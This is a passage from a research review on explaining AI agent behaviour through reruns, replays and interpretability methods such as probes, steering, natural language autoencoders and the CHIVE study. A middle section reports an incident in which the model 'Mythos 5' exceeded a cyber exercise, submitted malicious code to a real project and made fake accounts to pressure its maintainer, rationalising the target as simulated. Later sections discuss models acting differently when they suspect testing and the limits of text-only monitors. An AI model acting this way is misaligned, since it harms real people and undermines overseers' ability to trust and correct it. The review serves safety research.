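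Testing every item in a long history takes many reruns and produces false alarms. Testing 40 items 20 times each takes 800 changed reruns, and even if no item has any effect, about two will appear to have one at the usual 5% significance level. The investigator can use attribution scores to narrow the list, then check the items that look important with a fresh set of reruns.

More reruns of one case also can't show whether the result holds for others. A thousand replays of the refund would precisely measure how much the old cases influenced the decision about this customer's parcel, but those cases might have no influence on a complaint about a broken kettle.

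### The next action and the final outcome

The example above tests only the next action, so the harness can discard each payment request without carrying it out. To find out whether the customer ends up with a refund, an investigator has to let each rerun continue to the end. The two tests can give quite different results.

Suppose the agent, without the old cases, usually asks customers what they would like, and many ask for their money back. The rate of immediate refunds might fall from 90% to 25%, while the share of runs that end in a refund falls only from 95% to 70%. Small effects can also add up over a run. An instruction that adds a 1% chance of deleting a file at each of 50 steps would be hard to detect in a test of one action, but it would lead to a deletion in about 40% of runs.

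Once the runs diverge, their later steps no longer correspond. Aghzal and colleagues removed the web agent's chosen action from its list. This produced the kind of error they were studying in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were not comparable after one step. The investigator can still compare how often each version ends in a refund, but not what the agent did at step 12 of each run.

Full reruns also need simulated versions of any outside services that can't be reset, which adds another difference from the original run. The model's behavior may change if the simulated replies look artificial.

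*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) debugs groups of agents by testing how edits to a failed run affect the final outcome. A language model reads the run's log and proposes where it went wrong. The system then edits a message or plan at that point and lets the agents continue. On failed runs of Magentic-One, the five-agent system in the Who&When benchmark, the edits turned 18% to 28% of failures into successes, and the tests confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of the proposed explanations. On maths problems with a different agent framework, DoVer recovered 49% of failed runs. Sometimes any of several edits could repair the same run, which is a problem for the idea that each failure has one decisive error.

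If editing one part of a failed run makes it succeed, that doesn't prove the edited part caused the failure. Some failed runs would succeed if the agents tried again, so the success rate after an edit means little unless it is compared with the rate for unchanged reruns. An edit can also fix a run by adding something new, without correcting the original cause. For example, telling the refund agent never to pay without approval would stop the refund, whatever had caused it.

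The 2026 compaction experiment described earlier, in which an email agent lost an instruction to wait, included such a comparison. Repeating the instruction cut the share of sessions with unapproved deletions by 17 percentage points, with a rough 95% interval of 6 to 28 points.

### Replaying a real incident

In a July 2026 exercise, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's model Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious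 code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

During that run, the model called the people it was targeting "personas". It may have mistaken them for part of the exercise. If so, evidence that they were real should have stopped it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replay. They restarted the model just before it submitted the code, using a compacted summary of its work to which they had added up to 16 clarifications. Some stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the authorised targets, that the project's apparent link to the exercise was a coincidence, or that the attack would have real consequences. Others removed details that the model had cited as signs of a simulation. A simulator without internet access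 answered the model's tool calls, and each rerun could last up to 50 turns.

They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. At the levels in between, they chose the clarifications at random, so the design tests the effect of the amount of evidence but can't isolate the effect of any one fact. Even the version with no clarifications differed slightly from the original, because they had replaced misleading words such as "persona" in every version.

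The clarifications made no visible difference to the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued to prepare or attempt an attack in all 25 replays, although a true rate as low as about 86% could produce that result.

In separate copies of the same situation, the researchers asked the model whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was out of scope. After about four clarifications, it answered yes more often than not. So when left to work, the model often carried on with an attack that it judged harmful when asked. Five of the six other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said that doing so would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and did was clear in just three of the seven.

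This is good evidence against the simple explanation that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated, since changing the evidence it saw changed its answers about the maintainer but not its actions. However, the model may not have been weighing the harm as it worked. Across the models, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so the question may have prompted a judgement that the model would not otherwise have made.

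In the 25 replays with all 16 clarifications, the researchers asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn. As its attack went on, the model became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated. Another model, Claude Opus 5, reviewed the tool results from those runs and judged that they counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, gave no evidence in 6, and supported a link in 1. The belief that the maintainer was simulated therefore seems to have followed the attack more than it caused it.

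Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning". They catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, such as inferring from a file for AI coding tools that the maintainer was an AI. All 15 supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. This suggests motivated reasoning, but the maintainer was real, and invalid arguments are easier to notice when they lead to a false conclusion. The researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that helped the model finish its tasks, but they couldn't confirm this without access to the training data or process.

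### Why the restart point matters

Anthropic ran its own replays and found that a warning could prevent an attack if it came early enough. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays without a warning about harm to real people, and in 13% when the warning was added before the attack began. Once the attack was under way, new evidence raised the share of replays in which the model stopped from 2% to 5%.

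| Investigators | Restart point | Change to the context | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, reported by Infobae | Before the attack | Warning about harm to real people | Share that attacked fell from 83% to 13% |
| Anthropic, reported by Infobae | During the attack | Evidence that the developers were real | Share that stopped rose from 2% to 5% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | During the attack | 16 clarifications | 25 of 25 continued |
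| Järviniemi and colleagues | During the attack | 16 clarifications and an order not to attack | 3 of 25 continued |

Similar information had an effect of 70 points at the earlier moment and 3 points at the later one. An investigator might conclude that the model was indifferent to harm after replaying only the later moment, or that it had merely lacked a warning after replaying only the earlier one. Anthropic attributes the difference to "momentum", meaning that the model's own progress notes led it to treat its approach as already sound.

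AISI's replays fit this account. They started from a summary that was itself a set of progress notes, and even with all the clarifications, it still listed further steps against the maintainer among the model's next tasks. The model therefore received facts that were reasons to stop the attack alongside a plan to continue it. This context is somewhat contradictory, but long-running agents do work from such notes, which would often contain both a late correction and an old plan.

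The last row of the table also fits. A section headed with an order not to attack cut Mythos 5's attack rate by 88 points, with a 95% interval of about 66 to 96. Mythos 5 still sometimes attacked, which AISI stresses and which is a serious failure. The 16 clarifications already included a statement that the maintainer was out of scope, so the order mainly added a direct command to stop and undo earlier actions. Mythos 5 responded far more to a command than to facts from which it should have drawn the same conclusion.

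### Other runs and other models

These AISI replays all began from one transcript, so Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the behaviour was more general. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, while none of the other six exceeded 8%. Anthropic found a similar gap when it replayed the original incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the incident, while three other models did so in 0% to 13% of replays from the same point.

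Simulated tool results make some of these comparisons hard to interpret. In 89% of its runs in the 100 scenarios, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated, and the researchers left it out of their main replay results for the same reason. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 9% of its replays of the incident, so simulated results probably don't explain its conduct.

Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often, but they were also more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, meaning whether they act as intended. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the drop in attacks. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment. Replays that removed the signs of a test could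 help separate the two explanations, if investigators could work out which signs the models had noticed.

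## Looking inside the model

A replay can show that a piece of text changed what an agent did, but not how the model got from the text to the action. It also can't directly show whether the model suspected it was being tested. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer such questions by studying the model's internal computations, which outsiders can inspect only in open models.

### The main methods

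An LLM passes each token through a stack of layers. At each layer the token has an activation, a long list of numbers that holds what the network has computed about it so far. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and feed-forward networks process each token separately. Researchers use several methods to study these parts:

- A linear probe predicts something, such as whether the agent is about to issue a refund, from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations.
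- Steering pushes activations in a chosen direction while the model runs, to see whether its output changes.
- Activation patching copies activations from one run into another. If this restores a refund that had disappeared, the copied activations carry information that matters to the decision.
- A circuit is a group of connected components that together carry out a recognisable operation, such as copying a name from earlier in the text.
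- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents.

A probe shows only that an activation contains some information. Steering and patching can test whether the model's output depends on it.

### A web agent that invents buttons

In November 2026, Aghzal and colleagues applied all of these methods to a web agent that ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The agent worked on live websites for up to 10 steps per task. At each step, its prompt contained the task, a simplified version of the page, up to three earlier steps and a list of available actions. The model had to write one sentence of reasoning and then choose an action from the list. The instructions told it, in capital letters, not to use any other action.

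Of the agent's 2,071 actions in 300 episodes, 32.6% named a page element that was not on the list of available elements. In one task, the agent had to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on the website of the car dealer CarMax. It tried to type into a box labelled "Search make, model, or keyword", which was not on the list. Clicking the "Shop" link would have been valid.

The most common invented elements had names like "Search", "Explore" and "Find". The logit lens converts an activation from a middle layer into the words the model would be most likely to output if processing stopped there. It showed that, in the later layers, the model settled on generic labels when it made an error and on words from the page when it didn't. When it made an error, the model seems to have picked a strategy that would work on a typical website, then named the element that the strategy needed.

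The harness could catch all of these errors by comparing each action with the list, so detecting them doesn't require looking inside the model. But because the errors are easy to identify, they are a convenient test of whether internal methods can explain them.

### Predicting the error

The researchers trained probes on 1,433 actions and tested them on 356 actions from other episodes. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe at layer 18 predicted errors with an AUC of 0.80. AUC stands for "area under the curve" and has a simple meaning:

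AUC = P(score of a random error > score of a random valid action).

Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1. An AUC of 0.80 doesn't mean the probe is right 80% of the time. If the scores of errors and valid actions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the errors would also flag about 36% of the valid actions. At this agent's error rate, nearly half of the alarms would be false.

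Many mechanistic studies assume that a model makes a decision at the moment it writes that decision out. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that this assumption fails here, because the model's commitment to an invalid action is already present at the end of the prompt. A weaker interpretation is that the probe may have detected pages where errors are likely, such as those without a search box, before the model had settled on any action. A classifier given only simple facts about each page would help separate these possibilities, but the paper doesn't report one.

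Steering provides better evidence that the probe found something the model uses. The researchers turned the probe's weights w into a vector of length 1 that points towards valid actions:

v = −(w/σ) / ‖w/σ‖,

where σ contains the standard deviation of each number in the activation. They then pushed the activation along v with a strength α. The table shows some of the results. The selector is the text that tells the harness which page element to use.

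| Where they steered | Strength α | Errors corrected | Valid actions broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt, layer 18 | 40 | 41.5% | 10.8% |
| Start of the selector, layer 17 | 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% |
| Start of the selector, layer 17 | 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% |
| Start of the selector, layer 17 | 60 | 48.8% | 30.2% |
| Start of the selector, layer 17 | 80 | 0% | 96.9% |

The best result corrected about 85% of errors and broke 7% of valid actions, which is a large effect. The percentages are consistent with a test on 41 errors and 129 valid actions, which would put the 95% interval for the share corrected at about 72% to 93%. If the same rates held for every action, the agent's error rate would fall from 32.6% to about 9.5%. However, an action counts as "corrected" if it appears on the list, so the agent could still be clicking the wrong link.

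The 85% was also measured later than the early warning, at the start of the selector, when the model had already written its reasoning and begun the action. Steering at the end of the prompt corrected at most 41.5% of errors. The two main results therefore don't show that the model makes a firm decision before it writes anything and that reversing this decision prevents most errors.

### No small group of responsible parts

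Research on circuits usually assumes that a few components produce most of a given behavior. To look for them, Aghzal and colleagues amplified the feed-forward network in each layer tenfold, one layer at a time, and separately added noise to individual attention heads. Most of these changes had little effect on valid actions. The changes that did cause errors tended to produce nonsense, such as a string of zeros, rather than a plausible search box. The test is rather blunt, because a tenfold change probably takes the network far outside its normal range.

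Changing groups of components worked a little better. The best of dozens of combinations tripled the output of every attention head in layer 22 and halved the output of the feed-forward networks in layers 22 to 24. It corrected 8.9% of errors and turned 2.4% of valid actions into errors. Valid actions were more common than errors, so this comes to about 29 corrections and 16 new errors per 1,000 actions. Another combination corrected 5.9% of errors but turned 27.6% of valid actions into errors.

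These weak results are compatible with the success of steering. Many components may each contribute a little to an activation, and steering can change their combined effect in a single intervention. It can therefore repair an error without showing which components caused it.

To find which part of the prompt was responsible, the researchers also took errors in which the model wrote "Search" and added noise to one part of the input at a time. Noise in the list of actions lowered the average probability of "Search" to 0.33. With noise in the task description or at the start of the selector, it was still 0.67 to 0.68. The list therefore influenced the error, even though "Search" was not on it.

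They then restored the original activations one layer at a time. The largest recovery, 0.36, came at layer 27, which appears to be the last of the model's 28 layers. This is weak evidence of where the error arose, because restoring the final activation at the point of prediction would bring back the original output regardless of the error's source.

Knowing that the list matters also doesn't show which of its properties matter. In a well-known study of factual recall, replacing "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum" changed the model's answer from Paris to Rome. No single replacement in a long list of links and buttons has such a predictable effect. The relevant text also varied from step to step, because in half of the valid steps the agent could use its history instead. Someone who tested only those steps might wrongly conclude that the agent never relied on the list.

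### No stable baseline

Activation patching works best on two runs that differ in one known way. Researchers studying grammar can compare "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" with "The key to the cabinet is on the table". The web agent's errors and valid actions came from different pages, tasks and histories, so no such pairs existed.

The replay mentioned earlier removed the agent's chosen action to try to make the model invent an element, but the model did so in only 38% of cases. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Agents*, by Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, reports that in the other 62% the model chose another valid action, as a good agent should.

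The paired runs then diverged, choosing the same action only 28% of the time at the next step. The average overlap between their pages (shared words divided by all distinct words on either page) was 0.52. An activation from one run would have little meaning in the other, because the agents were seeing different page content.

This problem is serious for comparing later steps but less so for the first step. In the 38% of cases that worked, the two prompts differed only by the missing action, so researchers could still patch activations between them. Those cases might not represent all errors, but they could help explain some of them.

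### Features tied to a format or to ordinary text

In another test, the researchers changed the list of actions from JSON, a common format for structured data, to a numbered list. The tasks and selectors stayed the same, but the probes became much less accurate. The best steering vector corrected 58% of errors, down from 85% with JSON, and still broke 7% of valid actions.

Part of what the probe had learned was therefore specific to the original format. Judging by the percentages, there were only 31 errors in the new format, so the 27-point fall has a rough 95% interval of 7 to 48 points. The vector still corrected more than half of the errors, which suggests that it had also captured something more general. A developer relying on such a probe would still have to retest it after any change to the harness, because a new layout could weaken it without causing an error message.

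Sparse autoencoders were less useful. Aghzal and colleagues used one with 131,072 features, trained on ordinary text, and looked for the features that differed most between errors and valid actions. The top ten mostly promoted words unrelated to the agent's behaviour. They suggest that ordinary text contains too few examples of behaviour such as tracking a goal or committing to a plan over many steps.

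That may be true, but they tested only one autoencoder, at layer 27, while their best steering results came from layers 17 and 18. Sparse autoencoders have also had disappointing results outside agent research. According to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, different teams got different results from the same model, and the autoencoders generally did no better than simpler methods at practical tasks such as lie detection.

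### Surface-level and trajectory-level failures

In their earlier, broader position paper, Aghzal and colleagues divide agent failures into two kinds. In a surface-level failure, the model writes something incorrectly. One of their examples is an agent that chose the right link for a Hong Kong tour but left out a closing bracket. In a trajectory-level failure, the output can be well formed, but the agent decides to do the wrong thing. For example, a user asked for Cristiano Ronaldo's World Cup statistics from ESPN's website, but the agent searched Google and ended up on Wikipedia.

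Trajectory-level failures can start with one bad decision or develop gradually, as when an agent drifts from its goal. The refund in the opening example is a trajectory-level failure because the payment call was valid but the customer had asked only for news. Studying the model as it wrote the payment tool's name might explain how it formed the call, but the old refund cases had entered the context much earlier.

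The position paper also treats the invented page elements as trajectory-level failures, because they reflect a strategy that doesn't fit the website. This is debatable, since the error is visible in a single action and the experiments didn't trace how a strategy developed over many steps. Going to the wrong website would have been a clearer example, although it is harder to check automatically.

The position paper identifies another assumption that fails for agents, namely that everything relevant happens inside the model. If a website changes between two runs, the same computation in the model can lead to different outcomes.

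Aghzal and colleagues therefore propose a "chain of attribution", which combines behavioural methods with mechanistic ones at several levels. For the refund, the chain might start with a trace that shows where the old cases came from. Replays could then test whether those cases made a refund more likely, and patching could show how they changed the model's decision. Starting with behaviour would narrow the mechanistic work to a particular step and piece of text. The web-agent experiments cover only the mechanistic level, so they don't test whether the full chain works.

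Aghzal and colleagues argue that behavioural tests are not enough by themselves because they can miss rare failures. They add that someone who knew how a model commits to a plan could monitor that process and stop a failure before it happened. The early-warning probe gives this argument some support, but its sensitivity to format shows that such a monitor could also fail unnoticed.

### What one small model can show

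The web-agent study is good evidence that standard methods can fail to explain a real agent's errors, since one case is enough to show that. It is much weaker evidence that these methods usually fail, because it covers one small model, one kind of agent and one kind of error.

A model that chooses an invalid action a third of the time may also differ from current models in how it makes decisions. Aghzal and colleagues cite evidence that even frontier models invent page elements when they can use only a few basic actions, so the problem isn't unique to small models. But similar errors could have different causes inside different models. Aghzal and colleagues list as an open question whether the same circuits appear in different types of agent. They argue that robots, coding agents and tool-calling agents pose the same difficulties, but they base this on how those agents fail, not on experiments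 that look inside them.

The study also does not test its methods on a single-step version of the task, which would show how much of the difficulty comes from acting over many steps. Most of the experiments examine one step at a time, and a chatbot picking one item from a long, messy list might show the same spread of computation and sensitivity to format. Only the failed attempt to create matching runs clearly depends on the agent's changing surroundings.

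### Tool choice, planning and long conversations

*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) applies mechanistic interpretability to tool use, including cases where agents skip a necessary call or make a needless one. It points out that logs are available only after the model has acted, when an early mistake may already have changed the rest of the run. For the refund agent, a signal before the payment call would be more useful than a full explanation the next day.

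Research on planning is further from studying real agents. A 2026 study by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues examines how far ahead language models plan, but Aghzal and colleagues count it among work still limited to toy environments or fixed settings.

They also cite Lampinen and colleagues (2026), who found that the directions representing a concept inside a model can change dramatically over a conversation. This could be a bigger problem for agents than the change of list format, because a developer can keep the format fixed, but the history has to grow as the agent works. A probe trained on the first few steps of the shop's conversations might give misleading readings by step 80, so the shop would need to test it on histories of different lengths.

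### Translating activity into text

A different approach uses a language model to describe an activation in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method from Anthropic that uses two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives an activation and writes a description of it. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the original activation.

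The researchers measure accuracy by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original activation, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because the training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true. They sometimes contain false details. For instance, when a text mentioned a historical dynasty, a description might name a king who did not appear in the text. The general themes were usually right, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

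Researchers can also use the method to test its descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. The model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is decent evidence that the plan affected the output, but planning one line of verse is much simpler than planning a 100-step task.

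In another case, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the prompts had been translated into English but the answers had not. Logs and replays of a run could not have revealed this cause, because it was in the training data.

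The descriptions can also mention suspicions of being tested that the model never wrote down. No one can check these mentions against the model's true beliefs, but they appeared more often in transcripts of tests than in transcripts of real use, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Similar descriptions could help investigators work out whether the newer models in the Mythos 5 replays behaved better because they suspected a test.

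Anthropic's researchers are also developing simpler tools, such as the Jacobian lens, which uses a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model is representing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that gives less weight to groups of activations that produce poor readings. This version revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, but they ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

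These tools reflect a change in the field's aims. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to more practical problems. Anthropic's team had also aimed to understand networks fully, by breaking them down into interpretable components. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar shift there, towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months.

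Lindsey also explains why the need has become more urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the text may miss more. Investigations of recent incidents also often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

Models may write out less of their reasoning, which Lindsey thinks makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. A monitor that described activations in words could still get details wrong. If it reported that the shop's agent was expecting a high rating when it requested the refund, the shop would have a good reason to rerun the case without the ratings, but it wouldn't yet know why the agent made the request.

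## Testing whether explanations are right and useful

An explanation can name the wrong causes, or name the right ones in a form that doesn't help the reader. These failures need separate tests because an explanation can pass one and fail the other.

Suppose replays have shown that the old refund cases raise the shop agent's chance of issuing a refund from 25% to 90%. Twenty shop managers who don't know this have to stop refunds that nobody requested. Ten read one explanation and ten read another, with these invented results:

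| Explanation | Effect of changing the factor it names | Managers who find a working repair |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent paid because the customer sounded angry." | With a polite message, the refund rate stays at 90% | 9 of 10 |
| "Memory records 4417 and 2093 raised the log-odds of the payment call by 3.3." | Without the records, the rate falls to 25% | 2 of 10 |

The first explanation is false, but it leads most managers to add a rule against refunding anyone who hasn't asked, which would stop these refunds whatever their cause. The second is correct, but few managers know what the two records contain. The false explanation could still cause trouble later, for instance if the shop assumed polite customers would not get unrequested refunds.

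### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

To test whether an explanation names true causes, an investigator can change the factors it names and rerun the agent. Suppose the shop tries every combination of the old cases and the carrier's report of a delay, and gets these refund rates:

| | Carrier reports a delay | Carrier reports no delay |
|---|---|---|
| Old cases in the context | 90% | 20% |
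| No old cases | 25% | 5% |

Let A be the set of actions that count as a refund, and E the factors that an explanation names. H is the original history, H₋E is the same history with neutral text in place of E, H_E keeps E and neutralises everything else, and H₀ neutralises everything. Then

necessity(E) = P(A | H) − P(A | H₋E)

sufficiency(E) = P(A | H_E) − P(A | H₀).

If nothing else in the history matters, the old cases have a necessity of 65 percentage points (90 − 25) and a sufficiency of only 15 (20 − 5). The agent would seldom have given a refund without the old cases, but they rarely lead to one unless the parcel is also late.

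Completeness concerns what an explanation leaves out. One measure is the gap P(A | H) − P(A | H_E), which should be close to zero. An explanation that includes only the old cases leaves a gap of 70 points, while one that also includes the delay leaves none. But a small gap does not guarantee that the explanation is complete. If the context held two copies of the old cases, an explanation that included the delay and only one copy would leave no gap. Removing that copy alone would change nothing, so its necessity would be zero, which would show that something else could take its place.

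Drop and Hold, described earlier, apply similar ideas to the log probability of a recorded action. All these measures require an explanation that points to particular pieces of text. Counterfactual simulatability, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2023, also works for ordinary prose. It measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

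The subtraction matters because a capable reader can often predict the behaviour from the transcript alone. The gain also depends on the reader, so it doesn't measure only whether the explanation is true.

### The CHIVE study

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used this idea to test explanations of behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme in August 2026. It works in four stages:

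1. The model under study answers each of 4,714 prompts 30 times. About 91% of the prompts come from real chatbot conversations, and the rest come from datasets with tools or standing instructions.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time. For each one, it writes a yes-or-no question that detects the behaviour in a single answer.
3. Opus 4.6 then investigates, usually with 10 to 15 experiments. Each experiment edits the prompt and collects 30 new answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 applies the yes-or-no question to every answer.
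4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the resulting explanation. The researchers keep explanations that average at least 8 out of 10 over five judgements.

In one case, the open model Gemma-3-27B was asked to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 answers, it claimed that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when the true range is 2 to 11. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The error rate was still about 93% when Gemma saw the function without the surrounding code, which ruled out the rest of the script as the cause.

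Karvonen and colleagues use the measured results as the correct answers, rather than the written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each investigation supplies up to two edits that changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 points and up to two that changed it by no more than 15. The investigator had thought the edits in the second group were worth trying, so a reader can't dismiss them as obviously irrelevant. After the researchers removed vague, confounded and irreproducible cases, Gemma's set contained 1,294 claims.

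A second model then read each transcript and estimated the probability that a given edit would change the behaviour. In some tests it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. Two of them, natural language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, appeared in the previous section. The third, an activation oracle, is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table gives the AUC for telling true claims from false ones.

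| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any of the predictors, and two of the tools made Gemini much worse. The result held for a second model under study, for different numbers of tool calls, and when the researchers put the discarded claims back.

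The tools usually picked up both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder explicitly stated the cause in three of the 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Its descriptions could also mislead. In one case, Gemma filled in a tool call with "xqc", the name of a Twitch streamer whom the user had never mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from a default value in an unrelated tool, and changing that value stopped the behaviour. The descriptions instead suggested that Gemma was thinking of famous streamers.

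Models' explanations of their own behaviour did no better, and didn't help any of five reader models predict the effects of edits. After the models were trained on CHIVE's explanations, their explanations helped the weakest readers but misled the strongest, because the confident predictions in the explanations were often wrong.

Training models to answer yes or no about particular edits worked better, and the trained models did about as well as Opus 4.8 reading the same transcript. But when the researchers trained two small models on identical data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour just as well as the model itself did. The same happened with the roles swapped. The researchers therefore found no evidence that the models had private access to their own reasons.

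### What CHIVE leaves out

The study covers behaviours that an edit to the prompt can switch on or off. In a note on the forum version, *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a co-author argues that tools for reading activations are most useful where such edits are impractical. For example, to test with prompt edits whether a model behaved well only because it suspected a test, researchers would have to stage a convincing opportunity for serious harm.

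That limit on the result is fair, but it doesn't show that the tools work in those harder cases. Karvonen and colleagues advise treating causal claims based on the tools as only suggestive evidence. They also point out that most of the case studies in Anthropic's system cards, the reports published with new models, don't compare the tools with simply reading the transcript.

Karvonen and colleagues made this comparison for four behaviours, including the case in the previous section where Claude answered English prompts in Russian. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for likely causes. In at least 60% of attempts for each behaviour, the first three guesses included the cause that researchers had found with a natural language autoencoder. For the Russian answers, a plain description of the problem might have been enough to make someone check the training data.

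### Planted causes

The planted factors used earlier to test stated reasoning can test any explanation method, because the researcher has measured each factor's effect. The test must include cases where the factor made no difference as well as cases where it did. Otherwise a method could get a perfect score by always naming the planted factor.

CHIVE found this problem using Reddit posts whose writers asked whether they had behaved badly, with a user's opinion added to each. In 150 cases the opinion had changed the model's verdict, and in another 150 the model would have agreed with the user anyway. When asked to explain the model's verdicts, Opus 4.8 attributed every one to the user's opinion. Qwen3-8B, the smaller of the two models under study, mentioned the opinion in about 1% of its own explanations, whether or not it had mattered. Both were right half the time, no better than guessing.

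A tester could put an old refund case into the shop agent's memory in some runs and an equally prominent but harmless record in others. Reruns would show which runs the refund case had affected. An explanation method should identify the refund case as an influence only in those runs.

Planted causes are often easier to find than natural ones. In auditing games, researchers train a model to have a hidden habit and test whether a tool helps someone discover it. The tools that failed in the CHIVE study had succeeded in such games. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because the trained habit appears in the activations as something foreign to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is an ordinary part of the prompt. They also cite a 2026 study by Hase and Potts in which a training method improved results by 35 points with planted hints but by only 2 points on more general questions.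 A method that fails on planted causes is therefore unlikely to be reliable, but one that succeeds still needs testing on ordinary runs.

### Why human labels can't replace experiments

Many benchmarks treat people's judgement as the right answer. *AgentHallu* (2026), for example, has a language model score explanations of faulty agent runs from 1 to 5 by comparing them with a cause written by a person. The score measures agreement with the annotator, who has seen only the visible record.

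One of CHIVE's cases shows how an annotator could go wrong. A model had to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and wrote in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. Most people would probably accept that explanation. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 answers. More annotators wouldn't have helped, because they would all have read the same misleading text.

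People can label facts they can check in the record, such as which tool result first contained an order number, and they can judge whether an action was justified. But they can't reliably tell from a transcript how the agent would have behaved if part of that transcript had been missing.

### A benchmark for whole runs

A benchmark that tested explanations of whole agent runs against true causes would have to specify:

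- a saved state from which anyone can restart each run, including the tools and memory
- the action to explain and the alternative to compare it with
- whether the test concerns the agent's next action or the final outcome
- the measured effect of changing each candidate cause, with the number of reruns and the margin of error
- the effects of changing related items together, since one copy can hide another's influence
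- plausible candidates that turned out to have no effect
- successful and uneventful runs as well as failures

No published benchmark appears to meet all of these conditions. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* comes closest in coverage, because it includes completed tasks and refusals as well as unsafe actions. For some unsafe actions, it also labels the chain of steps that led to them. But its labels come from reading the logs, not rerunning the agents. It also requires exactly one main cause per run, partly because a set of equal causes would be harder to label consistently. A refund that needed both the old cases and the delay would not fit. Most of its runs are fairly short. They average 7 to 22 components, depending on the source, and the labelled cause is only two to four places before the behaviour.

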